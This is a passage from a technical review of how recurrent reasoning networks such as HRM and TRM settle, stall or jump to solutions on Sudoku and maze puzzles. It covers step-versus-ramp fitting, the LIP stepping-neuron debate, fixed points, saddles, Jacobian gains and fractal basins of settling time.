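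The ramp can never fit worse, since a climb between two neighbouring iterations is a step. A fair comparison therefore has to make up for the ramp's extra freedom. One way is to fit both models to part of the data and compare their errors on the rest. The other is a penalised likelihood, which charges for every free value. A common one, the Bayesian information criterion, is

n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

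where n is the number of iterations, RSS is the sum of squared errors, k is the number of free values, and the lower score wins. With 24 iterations, the ramp has to reduce the squared error by about 12% to pay for its fourth value.

This formula assumes independent random errors, but running a recurrent network again under the same settings gives the same curve, so the errors are systematic misfit. Neighbouring iterations share these errors, so holding out every second iteration is also a weak test. A better test is to estimate the iteration of the jump from half of the blank cells, or half of NeuroSAT's literals, and check whether the other half jump at the same iteration.

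The choice of ramp can matter more than the scoring rule. Take a run of 24 iterations whose logit climbs from −11.5 to 11.5, by 1 each time, and fit three models to its probabilities:

| Model | Free values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 3 | 0.29 |
| Straight line throughout | 2 | 0.70 |
| Flat, climb, flat | 4 | 0.01 |

The step fits much better than the straight line, even with the penalty, although the run contains no jump. This is because the straight line has no plateaus. A ramp that can be flat at both ends fits far better than the step. On the logits, the straight line fits perfectly.

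Researchers can use simulation to estimate how often a test mistakes a gradual rise in confidence for a step. They generate gradual runs with the same length, levels and irregularities as the real ones, then apply the same readout and test. The false-alarm rate is the share of these runs classified as steps. The simulated rises should vary in duration, because with one point per iteration no test can reliably distinguish a two-iteration rise from a step.

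### The dispute over stepping neurons

Neuroscientists have already debated this at length. In the experiments, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. As the monkey judges the direction, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, change their firing rate. Averaged over many trials, the rate ramps gradually up or down, and many researchers interpreted this as the brain accumulating evidence.

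If a neuron's firing rate jumps at a different time on each trial, the average across trials can look like a gradual ramp, as Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*. They fitted two models to the single trials of 40 neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts with random noise until it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, it jumps once, at a random time, to a higher or lower rate. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better, by a measure that penalises model complexity. When they aligned the trials on the inferred jumps, the average firing rates were flat before and after a sharp change, but they warned that these plots alone could not rule out ramps.

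In *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed time, whereas the stepping model could put its transition anywhere in the trial. They estimated that the monkey used between 70 and 310 milliseconds of trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A real ramp could therefore have started at different times on different trials, and the comparison would have counted this variation against the ramping model.

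Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found another handicap for the ramping model. Its ramp could level off at the top but not at the bottom, so a falling ramp ended near zero spikes, whereas real neurons often level off at around 10 spikes per second. They simulated 32 data sets from the ramping model, and the test correctly identified 31 of them as ramping. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the test strongly favoured stepping, even though the data still came from ramps.

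The original method had passed its validation because the simulated ramps lacked the feature that made the test go wrong on real neurons. The real results fit this explanation, since it classified five of the nine neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second as ramping, compared with four of the other 31.

In *No cause for pause* (July 2017), Latimer, Huk and Pillow fitted a ramping model with a baseline and found that ramping and stepping were each better for about half of the neurons. They maintained their original conclusions, partly because stepping still did better when they used only the early part of each trial. In later work, the result continued to depend on modelling details. *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons* (2019) found that stepping did better under a more realistic account of spike variability, but that a ramping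 model with a baseline and a compressive output curve then did about as well.

In *Rate fluctuations not steps dominate LIP activity during decision-making*, Zhao and Kording (2018) warned that both models might leave out important sources of variation, in which case even the better-fitting one would be a poor description. Dopamine signals showed the same ambiguity. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports that about half of single trials fitted a ramp best and half fitted a step best.

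*Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (Talluri and Nienborg, 2024) describes more recent work that used better recordings, measuring hundreds of neurons at once, and further supported the gradual account.

Researchers can read every unit of a recurrent network at every iteration, so they don't have to infer a firing rate from scattered spikes, as they would with neurons. But the ramp model faces the same disadvantages here as it does with spike data. A gradual model of a confidence curve needs a free start time and a plateau at each end, at whatever level the real runs have, and so do the simulated ramps. If real plateaus drift slightly downwards, as the calibration argument in the previous section predicts for networks with a loss at every iteration, the simulated ones should too.

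### Aligning runs on the first solution

Shifting each run so that its own event falls at zero keeps the average from smearing the jump. Krishna and colleagues use r = t − τ, where τ is the first-solve time, so r = −1 is the last iteration before the solution and r = 1 is the first one after it. A run that jumps at iteration 20 then lines up with one that jumps at iteration 200.

Aligning runs on a chosen event can create an artefact, because the choice guarantees some change at that point. Suppose each run is pure noise, with 16 independent changes drawn from a normal distribution. The largest change averages 1.8 standard deviations, so aligning each run on its largest rise and averaging the changes across runs produces a spike of that height at the alignment point and almost nothing around it. With 512 changes per run, the spike is 3.0 standard deviations high.

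Aligning on first-solve time is less circular if the signal is something other than correctness, such as the hidden-state update, but the alignment can still affect the result. The answer is wrong at r = −1 and right at r = 0, so both the answer and the state must have changed. A large update at r = 0 might reflect only that some digits changed. A control for this is to look at iterations that change the answer without solving the puzzle. Krishna and colleagues made this comparison and found much smaller updates at those iterations in the part of TRM's state that holds the proposed answer. A stricter control would also match the number of digits that change, because a solving iteration may correct many at once.

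It also helps to compare two stretches before the event, such as r = −16 to −9 and r = −8 to −1. If the signal already differs between them, the change began before the solution.

Finally, the same runs should contribute at every value of r. A puzzle that the network solves at iteration 3 has no data at r = −8, so the left side of an aligned plot can consist entirely of slow runs while the right side also includes fast ones. Restricting the plot to puzzles solved after iteration 16 gives every run at least 16 iterations of data before the puzzle is solved.

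### What to report before calling a curve a transition

- The signal, how it combines cells, and the function that turned logits into probabilities.
- The iteration budget, the length of the run, the halting settings and the numerical precision.
- Logit curves for single runs, chosen by a stated rule, and the share of runs without a jump.
- The position and width of each jump.
- The number of wrong cells or violated clauses just before and just after it.
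- The fit of a ramp with a free start and free plateaus, and the false-alarm rate on realistic simulated ramps.
- For aligned averages, the same average around iterations that change the answer without solving the puzzle.

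## Telling solved, stuck and wandering runs apart

A run that ends with a wrong answer may be stuck, or it may still be moving and need more iterations. The output often looks the same in both cases. Ren and Liu proposed a way to sort such runs in their study of HRM (January 2026, revised in March). The study compares the output of individual runs on Sudoku-Extreme with the path of the hidden state.

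### Four kinds of run

Averaged over the test puzzles, HRM's loss falls smoothly from one segment to the next, and it falls faster the longer the network has trained. On a single puzzle, the loss drops to a fairly low value in the first segments and stays flat, then either falls to zero within very few segments or never does. Ren and Liu call the late fall "grokking", a term from research on training for when a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its examples. In an HRM run, however, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

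They plotted the hidden state along its first two principal components and sorted the runs by eye into four kinds:

| Kind of run | Ren and Liu's name | Output | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at once | Trivial success | Correct within the first few segments | Moves to a fixed point and stays there |
| Solved after lingering | Non-trivial success | Loss flat for many segments, then zero | Stays near one point, then leaps off at a right angle and reaches the solution |
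| Wandering | Trivial failure | Error stays high | Drifts or oscillates without settling |
| Settled on a wrong answer | Non-trivial failure | Error stays high | Converges to a spurious fixed point |

Ren and Liu don't report how many runs belong to each kind, so it's hard to say how often HRM is really stuck. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) report that the released HRM network solved 93 of 200 puzzles. In the solved runs, the average update to the slow module's state shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 over the 16 segments. The 107 failed runs stayed spread out and kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang present this as quantitative support for spurious attractors, but oscillation fits wandering better than settling, and an average over all failures can hide a minority that did settle.

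Evidence on whfailed TRM runs get stuck or wander is mixed. The runs that Krishna and colleagues could not get to a solution in 512 iterations typically kept moving until the end. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that failed TRM runs level off at stable attractors with high loss. These findings could both be true, since the loss can stay flat while the state moves in a loop.

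A run that cycles through the same five states is easy to misclassify because its updates never become small, even though it is as stuck as a run at a fixed point. Comparing each state with several earlier ones helps identify such loops. If a state nearly equals the previous one, the run has probably settled. If it instead nearly equals the state five iterations back, the run is probably cycling. If it matches no recent state, the run is wandering and might still reach the solution.

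### Two rival attractors

A run that is lingering at a wrong answer looks the same as one that has settled there, until one of them jumps. Ren and Liu studied this on a puzzle that HRM solves only after lingering at a wrong answer. They started the network from many points on the plane of the two principal components, around both the wrong answer and the true solution. For each starting point, they recorded the direction of the first update and how long the network took to solve the puzzle.

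The state consistently moved towards the closer of the two points. Runs that started nearer the true fixed point reached the correct answer in one or two segments. Runs that started nearer the false one moved to it and stayed for a large and variable number of segments, or never left. A clear line separated the two regions. Ren and Liu say that such competing points are ubiquitous among runs that succeed after lingering, but they show this in detail for only one puzzle. The plane also covers only a small part of the state space, since HRM's state has 41,472 numbers, 512 for each of 81 cells.

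Calling both points attractors is a problem because HRM's update is deterministic, so a run that has entered the basin of an attracting fixed point can never leave it. A run that lingers near a point and then escapes must have been outside that point's basin all along. It may have passed slowly along the edge of a small basin, or the point may be a saddle. The leap at a right angle suggests a saddle, because a run leaves a saddle along a direction in which it had hardly moved before. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that runs of several related networks stay near saddle points for long periods, and that these points correspond to nearly correct solutions.

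The size of the update can sometimes reveal a saddle while the output is still flat. Near an attracting fixed point the updates eventually keep shrinking, whereas near a saddle they shrink and then grow. In the two-number example from the first section, with r starting at 1 and s at 0.00001, the update falls from 0.5 at the first iteration to 0.016 at the sixth, then rises to 0.044 at the eighth, when the probability of "yes" is only 38%. The growth may not start until after the last allowed iteration, so small and shrinking updates at segment 16 don't prove that a run is stuck.

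### Counting broken rules

Ren and Liu wanted to know what makes a wrong answer attractive to the network. They suspected that it breaks few rules, and measured this with a conflict count. For every row, column and box, it adds one for each time a digit appears beyond the first:

E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the nine digits, and count(d, u) is the number of times d appears in u. A grid has E = 0 exactly when no digit repeats in any row, column or box.

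A 4×4 Sudoku, with digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes, is small enough to check by hand:

| | Solution | Two cells swapped | One of them corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 | 2 2 4 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Conflicts | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The swapped grid has two 1s in its first column and two 2s in its second, while its rows and boxes are all complete. Correcting the first swapped cell repairs the first column but puts two 2s in row 3 and two in the lower-left box, so the count rises to 3. Correcting the other cell then brings the count to 0.

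Any other single change to the swapped grid also makes the count worse, because it creates one repeat in a row and one in a box and removes at most one from a column. A procedure that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would never leave this grid, which is two cells away from the solution.

Ren and Liu found a similar landscape around the false point and the true solution. They decoded each state on the plane into a grid and counted the grid's conflicts. The false point lay in a shallow local minimum. Along the straight line from there to the true solution, the count rose slightly, forming a barrier between the two attractors, and then fell to zero.

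They add that it would be "premature" to say that HRM runs an optimisation algorithm on this count. The caution is justified because HRM can rewrite all 81 cells in one segment, so it does not have to cross the barrier cell by cell or follow that straight line. The count also ignores the clues, so a valid solution to a different puzzle scores a perfect 0. A more direct test would record the count at every segment of many runs. The count would never rise if HRM minimised it step by step.

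Rodrigues and Kang could predict with about 88% accuracy, from HRM's state, whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. However, erasing the directions that carried this information did no more harm than erasing random ones. The state contains information about conflicts, but there is still no good evidence that the network relies on it in that form. For comparison, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes a recurrent network designed to follow the gradient of an energy function.

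### Correct answers that do not last

On Sudoku-Extreme, once HRM has found the solution, later segments don't change the output. Ren and Liu found that this is not always true of much easier puzzles. When they blanked out one row or a single cell of completed grids, HRM kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. In one example, the answer was right for the first two segments and then became wrong. More rarely, HRM never got the grid right, even with one cell to fill in. This can happen because HRM outputs all 81 digits and nothing forces it to copy the given ones.

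The failures also undermine an argument for HRM's training method. HRM's designers justified blocking gradients between segments by assuming that a solved state s* is a fixed point, so that s* = F(s*, x). Write θ for the weights and J for the derivative of F with respect to the state at s*. Then

ds*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

Training keeps only the last factor, ∂F/∂θ. This is a reasonable shortcut if J is small, meaning that a slight disturbance of the solved state nearly disappears within one segment. The derivation applies only if the solved state is a fixed point.

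According to Ren and Liu, HRM drifts because it trains on very hard puzzles and gets little practice finishing easy ones. Their remedy, data mixing, adds copies of the training puzzles with a random share of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and the drift away from correct answers. The hidden states also became more regular. Runs on different puzzles with the same row blanked out now followed nearly identical paths, unlike in the original network.

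A plainer explanation is that a grid with 80 given digits looks nothing like the puzzles in the original training set. Data mixing doesn't show which explanation is right, because it supplies both the missing kind of input and practice at finishing.

In mazes, lost answers are the main cause of failure. When HRM finds the route, it nearly always does so in the first few segments. Rodrigues and Kang saw the same pattern in their averages, where the share of valid routes rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. So the long plateau followed by a jump depends on the task, even with the same architecture.

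### Giving the network more attempts

If a run can end up at the wrong fixed point, a different start might lead to the right one. Ren and Liu found that adding random noise directly to HRM's state did not help consistently. They instead varied the puzzle and the weights:

- Relabelling swaps the digits throughout a puzzle, for example every 1 with every 4, and reverses the swap in the answer. Each puzzle gets nine relabelled versions.
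- The checkpoint ensemble runs ten copies of the weights, saved about 1,000 training steps apart in the second half of training.

In both cases they discarded the runs that HRM's own halting output did not stop within the limit, and took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose as follows:

| Attempts | Original training | With data mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
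| Checkpoint ensemble | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled inputs | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Data mixing adds 4.9 percentage points to a single run but 11.5 points when both kinds of repeated attempt are used. It also roughly doubles the gain from the checkpoint ensemble. If each of ten checkpoints runs on nine versions of the puzzle, the best figure takes 90 runs, whereas TRM reaches 87.4% in one, so the comparison is not at equal compute.

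The only relabelling used on mazes was swapping the start and the goal, which raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.7%. The checkpoint ensemble reached 92.1%, and combining the two methods reached 93.3%.

Relabelling works because HRM learns a separate vector for each digit, so it treats a relabelled puzzle as a new one. A network that handled all digits symmetrically would give the same answer each time, apart from the changed labels, so relabelling would not help. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a network with this symmetry. In its evaluation, ordinary HRM solved 63.5% of 9×9 Sudokus, compared with 55.0% in Ren and Liu's. If the test puzzles were comparable, two training runs of the same design can differ in accuracy by almost as much as the checkpoint ensemble adds.

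Restating a puzzle also helps TRM. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* reports that equivalent restatements raised TRM's accuracy from 87.9% to 98.8%. Other restart methods have also since passed Ren and Liu's 96.9%.

### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to "guessing" than to reasoning. They argue that the network settles at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state. They give three reasons. First, most segments in a lingering run make no substantial progress. Second, a state that starts close enough to the solution reaches it almost immediately, so the earlier segments seem unnecessary. Third, repeated attempts help a great deal, whereas a person who works through a problem carefully should gain little from trying again.

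The word can't mean that HRM fills in digits at random. A puzzle with 50 blanks has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so 16 random tries would have almost no chance of finding the right one. HRM must already use the constraints heavily in a single segment.

The argument from repeated attempts is the weakest of the three. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, regardless of how each run works. A randomised search for a satisfying assignment also benefits from restarts, even though each run checks clauses and repairs violations systematically, because an unlucky early choice can lead a run into a region that is hard to leave.

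The accuracies also suggest that runs on the same puzzle don't succeed or fail independently. If they did, nine runs with a 55% chance each would include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. HRM with relabelled inputs reaches only 73.2%. Part of the gap may come from the vote, since a correct answer can lose to wrong ones, but the gap is so large that the same puzzles must often fail across relabelled versions.

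It is also unclear how many failures come from traps. Ren and Liu call spurious fixed points the central factor limiting HRM's accuracy, but this is hard to verify without counts of the four kinds of run. In *Resample the Answer*, Illouz (2026) solved 73.8% of TRM's failed runs on Sudoku-Extreme just by continuing them, so permanent traps can account for at most 26.2% of that network's failures there. HRM could be different, but a wrong answer at segment 16 is not enough to show that a run was trapped.

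The remaining claim is that the plateau contains no progress. A flat loss cannot establish this, as the one-number example in the first section showed. Ren and Liu have better evidence, because they also saw the hidden state stay near one point. But they saw it in only two of 41,472 dimensions, and slow growth along one of the others would not show up.

The closest published reply is from Rodrigues and Kang, who describe HRM as "constraint-aware iterative refinement", which sounds like the opposite of guessing. Part of their evidence is that the number of wrong cells falls steadily over the 16 segments, but that number is an average over puzzles, so it can hide jumps in single runs.

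Rodrigues and Kang also moved the slow module's state between segments of the same run. Copying a later state into segment 2 raised cell accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, and copying the state from segment 10 into the last few segments lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They take this as confirmation that the state improves steadily. But HRM applies the same update at every segment, so copying a later state backwards has nearly the same effect as adding segments, and copying an earlier state forwards has nearly the same effect as removing them. The result shows that more segments help on average, which the averaged loss had already shown.

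Deciding between the two descriptions requires evidence from within the plateaus of individual runs. If probes of the hidden state predicted the coming solution better late in a plateau than early in it, the network would be making progress that its output does not show.

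## Checking the hidden state for a change at the same iteration

A sudden change in the output may or may not come with a sudden change in the hidden state. Krishna and colleagues tested this on TRM with 1,000 hard puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, all from a list that members of a Sudoku players' forum had collected. They ran two versions of TRM, one with attention and one with an MLP, for 512 iterations each instead of the usual 16. After each iteration, they recorded whether the grid was correct and how far the hidden state had moved.

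### Early, late and persistent puzzles

They sorted the puzzles by first-solve time:

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Early: solved by iteration 16 | 592 | 744 |
| Late: solved between iterations 17 and 512 | 283 | 175 |
| Persistent: unsolved after 512 iterations | 125 | 81 |
| Share solved by iteration 16 | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| Share solved by iteration 512 | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Median first-solve time of late puzzles | 62 | 43 |
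| Middle half of those times | 33 to 130 | 28 to 100 |

With more iterations, each network solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles it had wrong at iteration 16. This share depends on the network, since a second attention network, from a separate training run, later solved only 43% of the puzzles it had missed (206 of 479).

Puzzles with higher difficulty ratings in Sudoku-Extreme did not take longer. For the attention network, the median rating was 20 for the persistent puzzles and 27 for the early ones. Among the solved puzzles, those with higher ratings were solved very slightly earlier (a rank correlation of −0.10). All 1,000 puzzles came from a list of very hard ones, which makes a correlation harder to detect. On 100 easier puzzles, both networks solved everything within 16 iterations, and the MLP network solved 66 of them at the first iteration.

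The networks also rarely lost a solution after finding it. The attention network solved 875 puzzles and kept the solution throughout in 859 of them. In the other 16, it lost the solution temporarily but recovered it by iteration 512. The MLP network solved 919 puzzles and never lost a solution. The first-solve time is therefore a reasonable marker for the end of a computation on these puzzles.

### The update at the solving iteration

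Krishna and colleagues measured the relative update δ, the size of the change divided by the size of what changed, separately for TRM's proposed answer y and its working memory z. Illouz notes that TRM's released code rescales both to a fixed length after every pass through the network, so an update can only change their direction, and δ corresponds to an angle. A δ of 0.1 is a turn of about 6 degrees, and a δ of 1 is a turn of 60 degrees.

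At iteration 16, the attention network's working memory was still turning by about 45 degrees per iteration on late puzzles (a median δ of 0.763), compared with 1.4 degrees on early ones (0.025). The late runs then looked like the persistent ones. By iteration 512, the working memory was changing as little in the late runs as in the early runs, but it was still changing in the persistent runs.

With each late run aligned on the iteration where it first solved the puzzle, the median update to the proposed answer rose from 0.238 (a turn of 14 degrees) one iteration before the solution to 0.878 (52 degrees) at the solving iteration. It then fell by more than a factor of ten. The update at the solving iteration was the largest of the run so far for 99.3% of late puzzles in the attention network and 99.4% in the MLP network. The effect was weaker in the working memory, where the update at the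 solving iteration was the largest so far for only 35% of late puzzles in the attention network and 74% in the MLP network.

When the answer changes, y has to change somewhat too, but it changed much less in iterations that altered the answer without solving the puzzle. The number of digits corrected at once may explain part of that difference. The slowdown after the puzzle was solved is harder to dismiss, because the network's working memory could have kept changing while the grid stayed correct, but in these runs the working memory slowed down too.

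In the MLP network, updates to the working memory showed no visible build-up before the solution. The average update was nearly the same in iterations 16 to 9 before the solution as in iterations 8 to 1 (a difference of 0.006, with a 95% interval that includes zero). The average then dropped by 0.40 over the solving iteration and the next seven. So the output and the hidden state change together, as closely as one measurement per iteration can show.

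A wrong grid on the plateau can still carry information about the solution. For the second attention network, Krishna and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring digits in each blank cell at iteration 16 and had a backtracking program search for a valid grid among them. This raised the number of solved puzzles from 531 to 754. Much of this gain comes from the search, since the program solves all 1,000 puzzles when it may use any digit. But in each of the 223 extra puzzles, the right digit was among the top four in all 55 to 60 blanks. With only three digits per blank, the total was 537, so the right digit often ranked fourth or lower in at least one blank. Krishna and colleagues chose to keep four digits based on the same puzzles they used for the test.

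### Two gains from one Jacobian

Small updates show that a run has slowed down, but not how it would respond to a disturbance. Measuring that response requires the Jacobian J, a table of how each number in the next state responds to a small change in each number of the current one. Adding a small disturbance v to the state changes the next state by roughly Jv. TRM's state in the attention version has 99,328 numbers, so the full table would have almost ten billion entries, but automatic differentiation can compute Jv without writing the table out.

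Krishna and colleagues computed two gains from the Jacobian J. The first is the gain along the run's own direction, which is the length of Jd, where d is a vector of length one in the direction the state was about to move. If this gain is below 1, the next update should be smaller than the current one. The second is the largest gain, which is the greatest length of Jv over all vectors v of length one.

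Two small matrices show why both matter. Suppose the state has two numbers and the run moves along the first:

| | Matrix P | Matrix Q |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 20 |
| Second row | 0, 20 | 0, 0.3 |

In both cases, the gain along the run is 0.3 and the largest gain is 20, to within a rounding error. A disturbance of size 1 in the second number then develops very differently if the same matrix applies at every iteration:

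| Iteration | Size under P | Size under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 12 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 0.8 |

P sends the disturbance back into the direction P amplifies, while Q moves the disturbance into the first number, where it shrinks. The long-run growth factor per iteration is the spectral radius, which is 20 for P and 0.3 for Q. A fixed point attracts nearby states if its spectral radius is below 1, no matter how large the largest gain is.

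The attention network gave these medians, from 50 puzzles in each group:

| | Gain along the run, iteration 16 | Gain along the run, iteration 512 | Largest gain, iteration 16 | Largest gain, iteration 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.25 | 26 | 27 |
| Late | 2.28 | 0.31 | 392 | 27 |
| Persistent | 3.44 | 2.09 | 529 | 317 |

By iteration 512, 96% of the early runs and 92% of the late ones had a gain below 1 along the direction they were moving, compared with 30% of the persistent ones. In the MLP network, the median gain along this direction was 0.47 for both solved groups and 2.82 for the persistent group. The largest gain in any direction stayed above 1 in every state that Krishna and colleagues examined, solved or not. Solved runs are therefore stable in the direction they are moving, but the network still strongly amplifies disturbances in some other directions.

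These gains were measured at five fixed iterations, so they show where each group ended up but not whether the gain fell at the solving iteration. The gain along the run is also closely related to the relative update, because it approximates the ratio of each update to the previous one. That approximation must fail for unsolved runs. An update that more than tripled at every iteration would soon exceed the largest change possible for a state of fixed length, yet the updates of persistent runs stay roughly constant. Their large gains show that these runs are sensitive to small disturbances, but a linear approximation cannot describe their large changes between iterations.

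The gain along the run can also be low when the answer is wrong. In the 21 mazes where TRM gave no valid route, the median gain at iteration 15 was 0.75, and 71% of the runs had a gain below 1. Their working memory changed by only about 0.2% per iteration. Most of these runs seem to have been settling on an invalid route.

### Following a small disturbance

To see what happens over several iterations, Krishna and colleagues disturbed the state by one ten-thousandth of its length and ran the disturbed and undisturbed copies side by side. The table gives the median distance between the two copies in solved runs, as a multiple of the original disturbance:

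| | After 1 iteration | After 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, most amplified direction | 24.4 | 0.10 |
| Attention, run's own direction | 0.38 | 0.012 |
| MLP, most amplified direction | 6.6 | 1.91 |
| MLP, run's own direction | 0.50 | 0.18 |

In the attention network, as with matrix Q, the disturbance first grows and then dies away. In the MLP network it grows less but lasts longer. The 95% interval for the last median there, 0.87 to 2.74, includes 1, so the disturbance may have either grown or shrunk after 16 iterations. The networks probably differ because less of the amplified disturbance in the attention network ends up in the direction that the next iteration amplifies most. The squared overlap between the amplified disturbance and that direction was 0.00005 in the attention network and 0.0018 in the MLP network. In both networks, the strongest amplification also ran mainly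 from the proposed answer into the working memory, much as Q moves a disturbance from its second number into its first. Krishna and colleagues didn't test whether this structure causes the later decay, and these measurements cover only 12 puzzles per group.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) provides independent evidence that the largest gain does not determine whether a run settles. The paper describes a recurrent solver trained with a penalty that pushes the answer to be a fixed point. Removing only this penalty left the largest gain at about 5.6, but the runs now drifted instead of settling. The network's score on Sudokus harder than those in training fell from 0.34 to 0.03.

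In unsolved runs, every disturbance grew, including those in random directions. In the MLP network, the distance between the two copies grew to about 4,000 times the original disturbance after 16 iterations, an average factor of about 1.7 per iteration. By then it was comparable to the length of the state itself. At this rate, a rounding error of 0.4%, the precision of the 16-bit format that TRM runs in, would reach the same size in about nine iterations. This may be why the same network solves slightly different sets of puzzles when the software computes attention with a different routine.

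### How long a run stays near a saddle

The late puzzles took anywhere from 17 to 512 iterations, and their ratings hardly predict which took longest. Saddle points provide one mechanism for such differences. Suppose a run passes a saddle at a small offset e along the repelling direction, and the update multiplies that offset by a factor m, greater than 1, at every iteration. After t iterations the offset is e·mᵗ. If the run leaves once its offset reaches some distance d, then e·mᵗ = d, and taking logarithms gives

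t = ln(d/e) / ln(m).

With an exit distance of 1, the run stays for this many iterations:

| Initial offset e | m = 3 | m = 1.5 | m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 11 | 48 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 23 | 97 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 34 | 145 |

For a given growth factor m, starting a hundred times closer to the saddle adds a fixed number of iterations, so the offset has only a modest effect unless m is near 1, and m matters more. With an offset of 0.01, a run would leave the saddle after 33 iterations if m is 1.15 and after 130 if m is 1.036. Small differences in m between saddles could therefore produce the full range covered by the middle half of the attention network's late solving times.

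However, a single saddle doesn't fit TRM's plateaus well. A saddle is a fixed point, so a state near one barely moves. But the working memory on late puzzles was turning by about 45 degrees per iteration. If saddles cause these delays, the runs probably pass several of them, or wander through a region with only a few exits.

### Starting states and solving times

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (September 2026) argues that this kind of wandering occurs. Its four authors, led by Jeffrey Lai and Anthony Bao, call it transient chaos, meaning irregular motion that is very sensitive to small differences but eventually ends. They studied several recurrent networks on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

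For each puzzle, they kept the network and the input fixed and varied only the starting state. They chose a random plane through the space of starting states, laid a grid of 200 by 200 points on it, and ran the network from every point. They coloured each point by its settling time, the number of iterations until the decoded answer stopped changing. The map is smooth for easy puzzles, but for hard ones it has intricate patterns that reappear under magnification. Two nearly identical starting states for a hard puzzle can therefore have very different settling times, even though both lead to the same answer.

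They measured this with basin entropy. They divided each map into small boxes, computed the entropy of the settling times in each box, and averaged over the boxes. If all the points in a box settle at the same iteration, the box's entropy is 0. If the points are spread equally over four iterations, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Basin entropy rose strongly with the average settling time, which they used as their measure of difficulty.

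Part of that relationship probably comes from how complexity is measured. If every run settles within three iterations, a box can contain at most three different times, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 3. The paper's two other measures of complexity closely track this one. "Difficulty" here means how long the network takes. The conventional ratings hardly predicted TRM's solving times, so a puzzle with a high rating does not necessarily have a complicated map. Some of the networks also produced maps that become simpler under high magnification, so their sensitivity does not extend to arbitrarily small scales.

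The paper links the patterns to saddles by following pairs of runs from neighbouring starting states. In one example, one run goes almost straight to the solution while the other makes a detour past a saddle. Decoding the state near saddles gives almost correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a few repeated digits or maze routes into dead ends. Puzzles where a run changed its decoded answer more often before settling also tended to have a larger maximum separation between neighbouring runs. This correlation fits a series of attempts better than a single long wait, but it does not show that each change of answer involves a saddle.

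If a run leaves such a region by luck, it should have about the same chance of leaving at every iteration. A rough calculation, which neither paper makes, tests a simple version of this idea on TRM. Half of the attention network's late puzzles needed at most 46 iterations after iteration 16. If all 408 puzzles unsolved at iteration 16 had shared that half-life, fewer than one would have remained unsolved by iteration 512, but 125 did. The chance of leaving must therefore differ greatly between puzzles, or some runs cannot leave at all.

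### Wrong attractors that turn into saddles

Lai, Bao and their co-authors also studied how such saddles arise. They trained a small looped Transformer to solve systems of eight linear equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate answers. At several points during training, they ran the network from many starting states on new systems.

Early in training, the network had many attracting fixed points, most of them with wrong answers. Each run went smoothly to a nearby one and stayed there. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost stability and became saddles, and runs began to reach the correct answer. Accuracy and basin entropy rose abruptly at the same time. Maps of settling time still showed the outlines of the old basins because runs still slowed near the former attractors.

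To find out where the sensitivity came from, the team separated the unknowns that direct substitution can solve from a core that needs several steps of elimination. They measured how quickly small disturbances grew or shrank in each group and found growth only in the core. In this network, then, the ability to leave a wrong answer and the long, irregular runs appeared together, and both involved the core.

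The example suggests a way to connect the studies of larger solvers. Training may turn most of a network's wrong attractors into saddles but leave some intact, and the proportion could differ between networks and tasks. However, the evidence that attractors become saddles comes from one small model, and there is no comparable record of HRM or TRM across training.

### Lasting trap or slow passage

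A saddle delays a run but, unlike an attractor with a wrong answer, doesn't hold it permanently. Ren and Liu described HRM's false points as attractors, even though some of the runs that lingered there later escaped. The fractal-basins study also reports that nearly correct answers stall runs and that the starting state matters, but it describes the delay as temporary.

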